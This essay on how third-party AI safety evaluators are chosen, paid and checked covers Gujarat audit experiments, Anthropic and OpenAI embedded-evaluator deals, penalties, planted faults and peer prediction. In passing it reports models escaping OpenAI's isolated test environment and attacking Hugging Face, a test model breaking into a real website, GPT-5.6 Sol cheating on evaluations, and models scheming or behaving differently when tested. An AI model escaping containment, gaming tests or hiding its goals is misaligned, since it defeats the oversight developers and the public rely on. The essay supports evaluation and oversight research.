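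Public funding removes the commercial tie, but it depends on a government's budget and its relations with the developers. Philanthropy has filled some of the gap. METR runs on donations from individuals and foundations, with some money from public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

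### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these choices comes from factory pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the readings to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

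The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated some of the auditors' readings soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged against the repeated ones.

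Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeated readings showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

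The plants' average pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. This means that honest reports can change what companies do when a regulator acts on them.

But each plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment doesn't show which part made the auditors more honest. Random assignment may have freed them from the fear of losing clients, but they might have kept lying if nobody had repeated their readings. The bonuses started a year later than the rest, which hints at their effect, but other things may also have changed between the two years.

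The AI proposals copy only part of the Gujarat reform. The AI Assessment Fund would select and pay evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie also mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the first one's work, but they don't describe a programme of repeated tests. If back-checks caused most of the improvement in Gujarat, the fund could cost a lot and have little effect.

AI evaluations are also harder to repeat than pollution audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with a standard instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Emissions vary from day to day, but that variation alone wouldn't keep putting auditors' readings just under the limit.

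A second team evaluating an AI model may find that the developer has already updated the model. To repeat an uplift study, the team has to recruit new novices, and small groups give noisy results. If the second team gets a higher score, it may have put more care into elicitation or used a technique that nobody knew about when the first team did its work. Two careless teams will usually agree because both find nothing, so a bonus for matching the second team's result is useful only if that team is careful.

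### Paying evaluators when developers react to them

The plants in Gujarat changed their behaviour when their auditors became harder to fool. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study what this kind of reaction means for evaluators' pay. Their mathematical model describes a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to check that they meet those targets. The private regulators act as evaluators, but a company they catch missing the targets may also have to slow down its work.

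The regulator moves first. It can spend 1 unit on good tools and skilled staff, or spend nothing and detect nothing. The companies see this choice, then decide whether to develop their AI safely or cut corners to get ahead of a competitor. If a regulator that spends the unit is likely enough to catch them cutting corners, they develop safely when it spends the unit and cut corners otherwise.

Suppose the government has 3 units to pay for each company that a regulator oversees. It can't see how careful the regulator is, but assume for now that it always finds out when the regulator misses an unsafe company.

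| When the government pays 3 units | Careful regulator's profit | Careless regulator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 3 |
| Only when the regulator catches an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator missed an unsafe company | 2 | 0 |

A flat payment doesn't affect whether a regulator chooses to be careful, since a careless one receives it too. If the regulator is instead paid a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a careful one deters companies from behaving unsafely and then has nobody to catch, so it earns nothing after paying for its tools. Bova and colleagues warn that it is "alarmingly easy" to choose incentives of this kind.

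The researchers recommend the third rule, which they call "vigilant incentives". It pays a careful regulator for deterring bad behaviour as well as for catching it. To see what would spread, they model populations of 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy whichever behaviour earns the most.

The earlier example of 1,000 models assumed that one in ten was dangerous however good the evaluator was, so a careful evaluator always had something to find. Whether that assumption holds depends on the danger. A developer can decide to stop skipping safety checks because its evaluator is good, which leaves the evaluator less to find. But it may be unable to prevent a model from learning enough biology to help a novice, although it can add safeguards once someone discovers the problem. The argument against bounties is therefore strongest for evaluations of a developer's conduct.

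Vigilant incentives depend on the government discovering what regulators miss. If it discovers a miss with probability *q*, a careless regulator expects to make 3(1 − *q*), and care pays only if *q* is above one third. More generally, when careful work costs *c* more than careless work, the payment *g* has to satisfy

*q* · *g* > *c*.

If the government discovers one miss in ten, it has to pay more than ten times the extra cost of care. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government that can monitor the industry well. They also warn against paying too generously, because strict regulators slow companies down even when the risk turns out to be low. Still, they find that when nobody knows how large the risks are, regulatory markets balance these dangers better than direct government regulation.

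The model also assumes that companies can see how careful their regulator is, even though the authority can't. This may be realistic, because a developer that hosts an evaluator knows how many people came, what they asked for and how hard they pushed. The authority could learn something by asking developers about their evaluators, but a developer has little reason to complain about a careless one.

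Formal models like this one have to leave out most of the other organisations involved. Dave and colleagues built a larger simulation with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, journalists and many kinds of customers. Language models can play the organisations and make their monthly decisions. One question that motivated the project was when an evaluator's independence affects the market. But the main case study is about whether to keep test questions secret, and they treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses for others to test, so it can't yet settle who should choose or pay an evaluator.

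### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work on site, which they call "embedded evaluation". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the confidential material and share their conclusions. Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

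Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without permission, although Anthropic can require redactions. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's. METR is in the top tier and SecureBio is in the lowest.

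OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, appeared earlier. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings. The published terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
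| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of the chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations, and records of past tests | Its findings on released models; OpenAI can request redactions |

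The developers chose all of these evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who will work at its offices, which lets it screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Screening people who will handle valuable secrets is reasonable, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out someone known for finding problems.

Payment varies more. METR funds its own work at Anthropic, while Anthropic pays Accenture. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week project, which is due to start in early December. OpenAI will provide the devices, workspace and computing power.

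Accenture's work is the least defined. It will include attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. In September the details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic promised Accenture's specialists access comparable to an employee's, but said in October that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

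Goodfire is closer to a contractor. It will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but the episode also shows that an evaluator's client can be its potential buyer, which none of the rules about fees would cover.

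### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's first report under the Anthropic agreement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

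That reason is plausible, since a description of how a company speeds up its research is worth a lot to its competitors. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check which is best, so they have to trust METR's judgement, much as they have to trust whoever writes a clean report. METR's right to disclose the redactions helps. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

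An evaluator can also show how its opinion changed after it talked to the developer. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated AI research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, with an appendix on the differences. If a developer talked its evaluator out of a valid criticism, readers would be able to see the change.

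Transluce faces a tighter limit at OpenAI, where it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Only a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. The public might therefore learn nothing about the most recent model, even if it is the most worrying one. If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

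Suppose an OpenAI employee mentions to Apollo Research in conversation that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or rumour, but it also lets the company keep a true and embarrassing statement out of the report if no record exists.

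OpenAI's seven principles for assessors also call for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often allow this delay, because publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. The delay needs a firm end date, or the developer could postpone the report by never finishing the fix.

### What the critics want

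Most criticism of OpenAI's agreements concerns access. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees who want to report something their managers would dislike may therefore stay silent.

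In a reply also carried by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI points out that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting formal statements about what they learn informally. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

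Mother Jones makes the more fundamental objection that a developer shouldn't be able to set different terms for each evaluator or have the final say over what evaluators investigate. The objection holds even though the publication's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. If OpenAI gives one evaluator less access than another, outsiders can't easily tell whether the evaluator needed less for a narrower task or OpenAI had something to hide. Mowshowitz is more positive. He thinks OpenAI chose four good organisations to do useful work that nobody forced it to commission, but that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

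More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, set out minimum conditions in a public letter in September. AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. The second condition is hard to meet for a consultancy such as Accenture, which helps businesses and governments use AI. The third rules out a bounty for finding danger as well as a bonus for clean reports. It needn't rule out an accuracy bonus like the one Gujarat's auditors received, because that bonus depended on whether a second team got the same reading, whatever the reading was.

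Another objection is that the teams are too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

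Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 months of work in total. That is within the 10 to 100 months of work that Stein and colleagues estimated for probing one model's dangerous abilities. But Apollo is looking only at whether models might secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. The team may be large enough for that work but still far too small to assess the whole company.

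### What the law settles

Both companies link their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the government and six technology companies signed in September 2026. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, describes the accord as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description specifies who picks the evaluator or what the evaluator can publish, and a company could meet a pledge worded in either way with an evaluator from the bottom tier of Anthropic's scheme.

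State laws go further in that developers can't withdraw from them. California's SB 53 doesn't make developers hire outside evaluators, but large developers must disclose how much, if at all, outside evaluators took part in assessing their catastrophic risks. Illinois requires audits. Whether a compulsory audit is better than a voluntary one depends on the same four choices. A developer that must buy an audit but can choose its auditor will be tempted to look for the cheapest one the law accepts, and evaluators that want the work will know this.

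An authority could take over selection first, since that costs little and doesn't require it to handle anyone's secrets. It could keep a list of qualified evaluators and draw one at random for each developer, while developers continued to pay a fixed fee. At present the list would be very short. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other staff so that neither company's secrets reach the other. Random assignment would make little difference until more organisations can do this work, and they are unlikely to hire the necessary people without a steady source of money, so the levy and the draw would probably have to start together.

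## Checks that make evaluation quality visible

Choosing evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would remove their reason to please developers. Evaluators could still save money by doing the work badly, as long as nobody could tell. An authority therefore needs a way to detect careless work and a penalty large enough to outweigh the savings, given the chance of being caught.

### How large a penalty has to be

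Suppose an evaluator, which may be the developer itself, saves *s* by being careless. The authority back-checks a share *b* of all evaluations, and each back-check exposes carelessness with probability *d*. A penalty of *P* deters carelessness if

*b* · *d* · *P* > *s*.

If skimping on elicitation saves $2 million, and the authority back-checks one evaluation in ten and exposes carelessness half the time, the penalty must exceed $40 million to deter skimping.

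The fines in California's SB 53 are far too small. They go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million, according to the clause Kodama and Chen quote. At the odds above, a $1 million fine deters savings of up to $50,000. Even if the authority caught every careless developer, it would have to prove more than two violations to deter a saving of $2 million.

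The EU can fine a developer 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Counting a euro as a dollar for simplicity, the maximum fines compare as follows:

| Developer's yearly turnover | SB 53 maximum (one violation) | Saving that deters | EU maximum | Saving that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | none | none | $15 million | $750,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $50,000 | $30 million | $1.5 million |
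| $5 billion | $1 million | $50,000 | $150 million | $7.5 million |
| $50 billion | $1 million | $50,000 | $1.5 billion | $75 million |

The maximum EU penalty reaches $40 million at a turnover of about $1.3 billion, so it could deter the largest developers, but not small ones, from saving $2 million. A developer that expects to pay only a tenth of the maximum would need a turnover of $13 billion before the threat outweighed the saving.

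An earlier release may also tempt a developer more than the money saved on testing. In the earlier example of a very profitable model, releasing it a month sooner was worth about $250 million. If a careless evaluation saved the developer that month, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to deter it, which is 3% of a turnover of $167 billion.

A small outside evaluator couldn't pay $40 million, but the authority could bar it from future work instead. If a ban would cost the evaluator $10 million in lost profit, the authority would have to expose at least 20% of careless evaluations, rather than 5%, to offset a $2 million saving.

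Employees can raise the chance that rushed evaluations are exposed, at little public expense, because the people who ran the tests know whether they had to rush. SB 53 protects California-based employees who report that a developer broke its own safety framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to Kodama and Chen, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation since August 2026.

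### Why repeating a test exposes so little

A 50% chance of exposure is optimistic if the back-check only repeats the test. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the careless evaluator misses 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. If the two parties' mistakes are independent, careful back-checks of every model would find 64 of those 80. But the careful evaluator also misses 20, and back-checks would find 16 of those.

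Carelessness therefore raises the chance that a back-check finds a miss by only 4.8 percentage points, from 1.6% to 6.4%. If the authority punishes every miss, it punishes some careful evaluators too, so only this difference gives evaluators an incentive to take care. If the authority back-checks one evaluation in ten, the penalty has to exceed $417 million, instead of $40 million, to deter carelessness. The auditors in Gujarat were easier to catch because every factory emitted something that a second team could measure.

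### Planting faults

An authority can give an evaluator a model with a known fault, without disclosing the fault, and check whether the evaluator finds it. This lets the authority test the evaluator without waiting for a dangerous model to appear. Suppose the careful evaluator finds 80% of planted faults and the careless one finds 20%, a gap of 60 percentage points. If the authority plants a fault in one evaluation in ten, the necessary penalty falls to about $33 million.

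A few planted faults also reveal a lot about an evaluator, whereas ten clean reports on ordinary models barely distinguished the careful evaluator from the careless one. If three models have planted faults, the careful evaluator has a 90% chance of finding the fault in at least two of them, and the careless one has a 10% chance.

Marks and colleagues (2025) reported an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective that its trainers had deliberately given it. An authority could test elicitation the same way. Trainers could give a model a harmless skill that it shows only after a lot of prompting or fine-tuning, and the authority could see whether evaluators discover it.

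*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses a similar problem in data labelling, where people check answers that an AI system has suggested. The system is wrong with probability *p*. A worker who puts in effort *e*, at a cost of *c*(*e*), corrects a wrong answer with probability *q*(*e*). When the system is rarely wrong, a worker who approves every answer without reading it is nearly always right, much like an evaluator who calls every model safe.

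They prove that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, the average pay needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as *p* falls. For a worker who doesn't mind risk and earns in proportion to correct answers, this pay grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More elaborate pay formulas might slow this growth but can't stop it.

Their remedy, which they call sentinel auditing, is to show the worker a deliberately wrong answer on a random share ρ of tasks and pay a bonus *b* for each one the worker corrects. The worker's best effort then satisfies

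ρ · μ(*b*) · *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*),

where μ is the value the worker places on money. The system's own error rate doesn't appear in the equation. In the paper's simple version, *q*(*e*) = *e*, *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2 and the worker doesn't mind risk. An effort of 0.8 costs the worker 0.32 per task, and a buyer that wants this effort has to pay the following:

| How often the AI system is wrong | Average pay per task, if each correct answer earns a reward | Average bonus per task, with planted errors in 10% of tasks |
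|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.84 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 79.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 799.8 | 0.64 |

Pay can't be negative in the model. An authority that can impose fines avoids the enormous wage bill, but its fines have to grow as dangers become rarer, just as wages would.

Yin and colleagues also report that, in simulations, their method cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The simulated workers' effort follows the formula, so these figures don't show how real people would respond.

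The guarantee depends on workers knowing that some tasks contain planted errors but not which ones. That is plausible for someone who checks thousands of labels, but an evaluator may see only a few models a year and could become suspicious of one that arrives without the usual paperwork. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI system's real past mistakes as the planted errors, because they look natural. In safety evaluation, the equivalent would be an old model with a danger that earlier evaluators missed, but a good evaluator has probably read about it.

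A planted model also takes up an entire evaluation. Planting items inside a real evaluation takes less work. For example, Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models involved scoring about 1,000 long conversations for misuse, and an authority could slip 50 conversations with known misconduct into a set like that. This would reveal careless scoring, but not careless elicitation. Both methods show only whether the evaluator can find the kinds of faults that someone thought to plant.

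Paying evaluators a bonus for finding planted faults could also conflict with professional rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the researchers' open letter described earlier, rules out pay that depends on findings. Read literally, this rule covers the bonus. An authority could instead use planted faults as an entrance exam and give real work, at a fixed fee, only to evaluators that pass. But an exam measures what a team can do when it tries, and the team may try less hard once it has the job.

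### Spending a limited inspection budget

An authority with few inspectors has to decide where to send them. Suppose an evaluator earns *T* for its work, and careful work costs it κ more than careless work. Suppose also that a careless evaluator is always caught if inspected, and then earns nothing. If harm is too rare to affect its decision, the evaluator will be careful when the chance of inspection is at least κ/*T*.

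Suppose there are four evaluators, each earning 10, and care costs each of them 5, so each needs a 50% chance of inspection to be careful. If the authority can afford only one inspection and picks one of the four at random, each faces a 25% chance and none has reason to be careful. If it picks between only two of them, each of those two faces a 50% chance and will be careful. The authority could also pay each evaluator 20, which would cost 40 more in total but make a 25% chance of inspection enough for all four.

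In Fallah and Jordan's model of safety inspections, the buyer can't accept even one careless agent, so it can't give up on two of the four. It has to raise the pay of agents it inspects less often. When some agents cost more to inspect than others, the buyer may stop inspecting many of the expensive ones, even if the agents are otherwise identical.

An agent can therefore benefit from making itself expensive to inspect. A developer might delete old versions of its model, keep test records in an awkward format, or insist that inspectors work only at its offices. The authority could charge the developer for the extra cost, so that making inspections harder doesn't lead to fewer of them.

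Inspections can also depend on past behaviour. Fallah and Jordan describe a scheme by Harrington (1988) that divides companies into two groups. The authority inspects one group more often and fines it more heavily, and moves companies between the groups according to their records. A careless evaluator then risks years of extra inspections as well as the fine, which helps when the law keeps fines low.

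### Paying two evaluators to agree

An authority can have two evaluators test the same model separately and pay them when their answers match. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) call this general approach peer prediction. It is attractive because the authority doesn't need to know the right answer.

Paying evaluators a flat amount when their reports agree works badly if most models are safe. Two evaluators who report "clean" without testing anything agree every time. Even when the other evaluator is careful, taking care raises an evaluator's chance of agreement only from 93.2% to 96.8% in the earlier example. Yin and colleagues' result about rising pay also applies to payments for agreement.

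The authority can instead pay more when the evaluators agree on the rarer answer. Careful evaluators report danger 8% of the time and "clean" 92% of the time, so suppose agreement on danger earns 1/0.08 = 12.5 units and agreement on "clean" earns 1/0.92 = 1.09. When the partner is careful, an evaluator can expect:

| What the evaluator does | Chance of agreeing | Average pay, with rare answers worth more |
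|---|---|---|
| Reports "clean" without testing | 92.0% | 1.00 |
| Tests carelessly | 93.2% | 1.20 |
| Tests carefully, with mistakes independent of the partner's | 96.8% | 1.78 |
| Tests carefully, with the partner's blind spots | 100% | 2.00 |
| Finds everything the partner finds, and catches 95% in all | 98.5% | 1.98 |

Evaluators now gain much more from being careful, so the authority has to spend an average of about 3 times the extra cost of care on each evaluator to make care worthwhile, compared with about 27 times under flat payments.

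But evaluators earn the most when they miss the same dangers. An evaluator that invents a better elicitation technique and finds dangers its partner misses loses money. If developers all used the same method, this problem would affect every model at once. The authority can reduce it by assigning teams that use different methods and by investigating disagreements instead of punishing them. The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to use several evaluation organisations and to let them publish where their conclusions differ.

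The payments also reward collusion. Two evaluators that agreed to report danger in every model would earn 12.5 units each time, so the authority has to require a demonstration of the danger that others can repeat. It can't ask for a similar demonstration of safety, so an evaluator that expects its partner to report "clean" without testing does best to do the same. Random pairing and secrecy about who is testing what make collusion harder, but the field is so small that evaluators may well guess who their partner is.

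### Registering the plan in advance

Before testing begins, an evaluator could file a plan with the authority, stating which tests it will run, how many attempts the model gets, how much time and computing power it will spend on elicitation, and what result would count as dangerous. It would then have to report on everything in the plan. A developer that commissioned three evaluations couldn't publish only the most favorable one, because the authority's register of plans would list all three.

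A plan also settles questions that evaluators might otherwise answer in whatever way suits them after seeing the results. One is how to count cheating, which greatly affected METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR already had a standard method for this, and an evaluator without one could register its choice before seeing the results.

The plan should probably stay sealed until the tests are over, because a developer that could read it might train the model to pass. Evaluators will need to change the plan, since nobody can list every elicitation attempt beforehand. The authority can allow changes that are dated and explained, as long as the evaluator can't erase the original plan.

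Registration takes little effort, but it has two large gaps. A developer can run private trials of its own model and register only the tests it expects to pass. An evaluator can also register a careless plan and follow it faithfully, so somebody with the right expertise has to read the plan and be able to reject it.

### Keeping records that others can check

An inspector needs records to find out whether an evaluator followed its plan. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists what government AI institutes from several countries think evaluators should document, including the purpose of the test, the model version and settings, the scoring method, any conflicts of interest, and how far humans checked automatic scores. The network also wants evaluators to report margins of error. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence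 interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

For elicitation, useful records include the approaches the team tried, the computing time and expert hours it spent on each, and why it stopped. These records help an inspector tell a careless evaluator from a careful but unlucky one, which is often impossible by repeating the test alone. They also make inspections cheaper.

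Old records can expose mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, argues that buyers should be able to learn months later whether their tests ran on a faulty setup. Anthropic searched records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in 2026 and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed until someone told them. In a separate test by the evaluator Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website because the test's made-up target had the same name as the site and the test environment, which was supposed to be isolated, could reach the internet. Irregular said the incidents its customers had disclosed came from the same fault in one test scenario.

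An evaluator writes many of its own records, so it can overstate the hours it worked. Computer logs are harder to fake, especially if they are stored on someone else's servers. For example, when an outside evaluator tests a model through the developer's API, the developer's logs should show roughly how many attempts the evaluator made, but not whether those attempts were any good.

Publishing everything would create other problems. The AAIMES Network says that evaluators should withhold details that would help criminals, and a large share of the test questions so that developers don't train on them. It distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer. An authority that received the full records in confidence could check an evaluation that the public can't.

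### Penalties after an incident

Some misses are discovered only when a model causes harm. The authority could hold back part of an evaluator's fee for several years and keep it if the model causes harm in that time. This requires no inspectors, but serious incidents are too rare for it to work alone. In the 1,000-model example, traceable harm followed 8 of the careless evaluator's clean reports and 2 of the careful one's. If the authority holds back $1 million per model, carelessness therefore costs the evaluator only $6,000 more per model on average. The authority would have to hold back $333 million to outweigh a $2 million saving from careless work.

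It would also sometimes punish careful work, because even a good evaluator misses some dangers. The authority should at least examine the records before it decides whether to keep the money.

Incidents are more useful for showing the authority where to look. After an evaluation misses a danger, the authority can inspect all of the evaluator's work, or every model tested with the same method. Existing rules provide some of the necessary information. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers that have signed the European code must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also analyse the root cause, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the documents for at least five years. The authority could require them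 to explain in the final report why the evaluation missed the danger.

### Checking the wrong stage

A back-check can confirm that an evaluator worked carefully even when the test had no chance of finding the danger. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an example. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models that escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment included both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked its usual guardrails and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. The public never had access to any of them.

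Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version couldn't have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. If a test has no chance of catching a danger, a clean report leaves the probability of that danger unchanged, at 10% in the earlier example, and planted faults, penalties and good records can't make the report more informative.

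Tests of a released model can still provide hints, such as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that METR reported in June. But that report couldn't show what the unreleased model would do, or whether OpenAI's test environment would contain it.

The general argument predates the incident. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before sale suits products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. Apollo Research gives three reasons why such testing doesn't suit AI. A model can do damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

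Apollo Research had proposed an alternative a few days before the attack. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. A finished model could hide this if it chose its moments well and nobody could understand its reasoning. Apollo Research thinks that earlier versions might give it away, before further training removed the visible signs. It suggests three levels of outside assessment:

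| What evaluators examine | What it could reveal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model saved during training | Bad tendencies that later disappear from view | Competitors could use large amounts of the model's reasoning to copy it |
| Training data and the tasks that earned rewards | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | The developer has to reveal closely guarded secrets |
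| A log of the developer's decisions during training | Whether the developer removed a problem or only its symptoms | Nobody knows how much correction of this kind is too much |

These assessments can run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn: "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo Research plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in persuading developers to commission them. Its team at OpenAI will follow models through training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

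An authority could choose which stage to check based on what the developer claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. If a developer claims that it monitors every internal use of a model, for example, an evaluator has to look at the monitoring system while staff are using the model. Claims about scheming are harder to check at any stage. Apollo Research says nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training, so even an evaluator with perfect access wouldn't know for certain what to look for.
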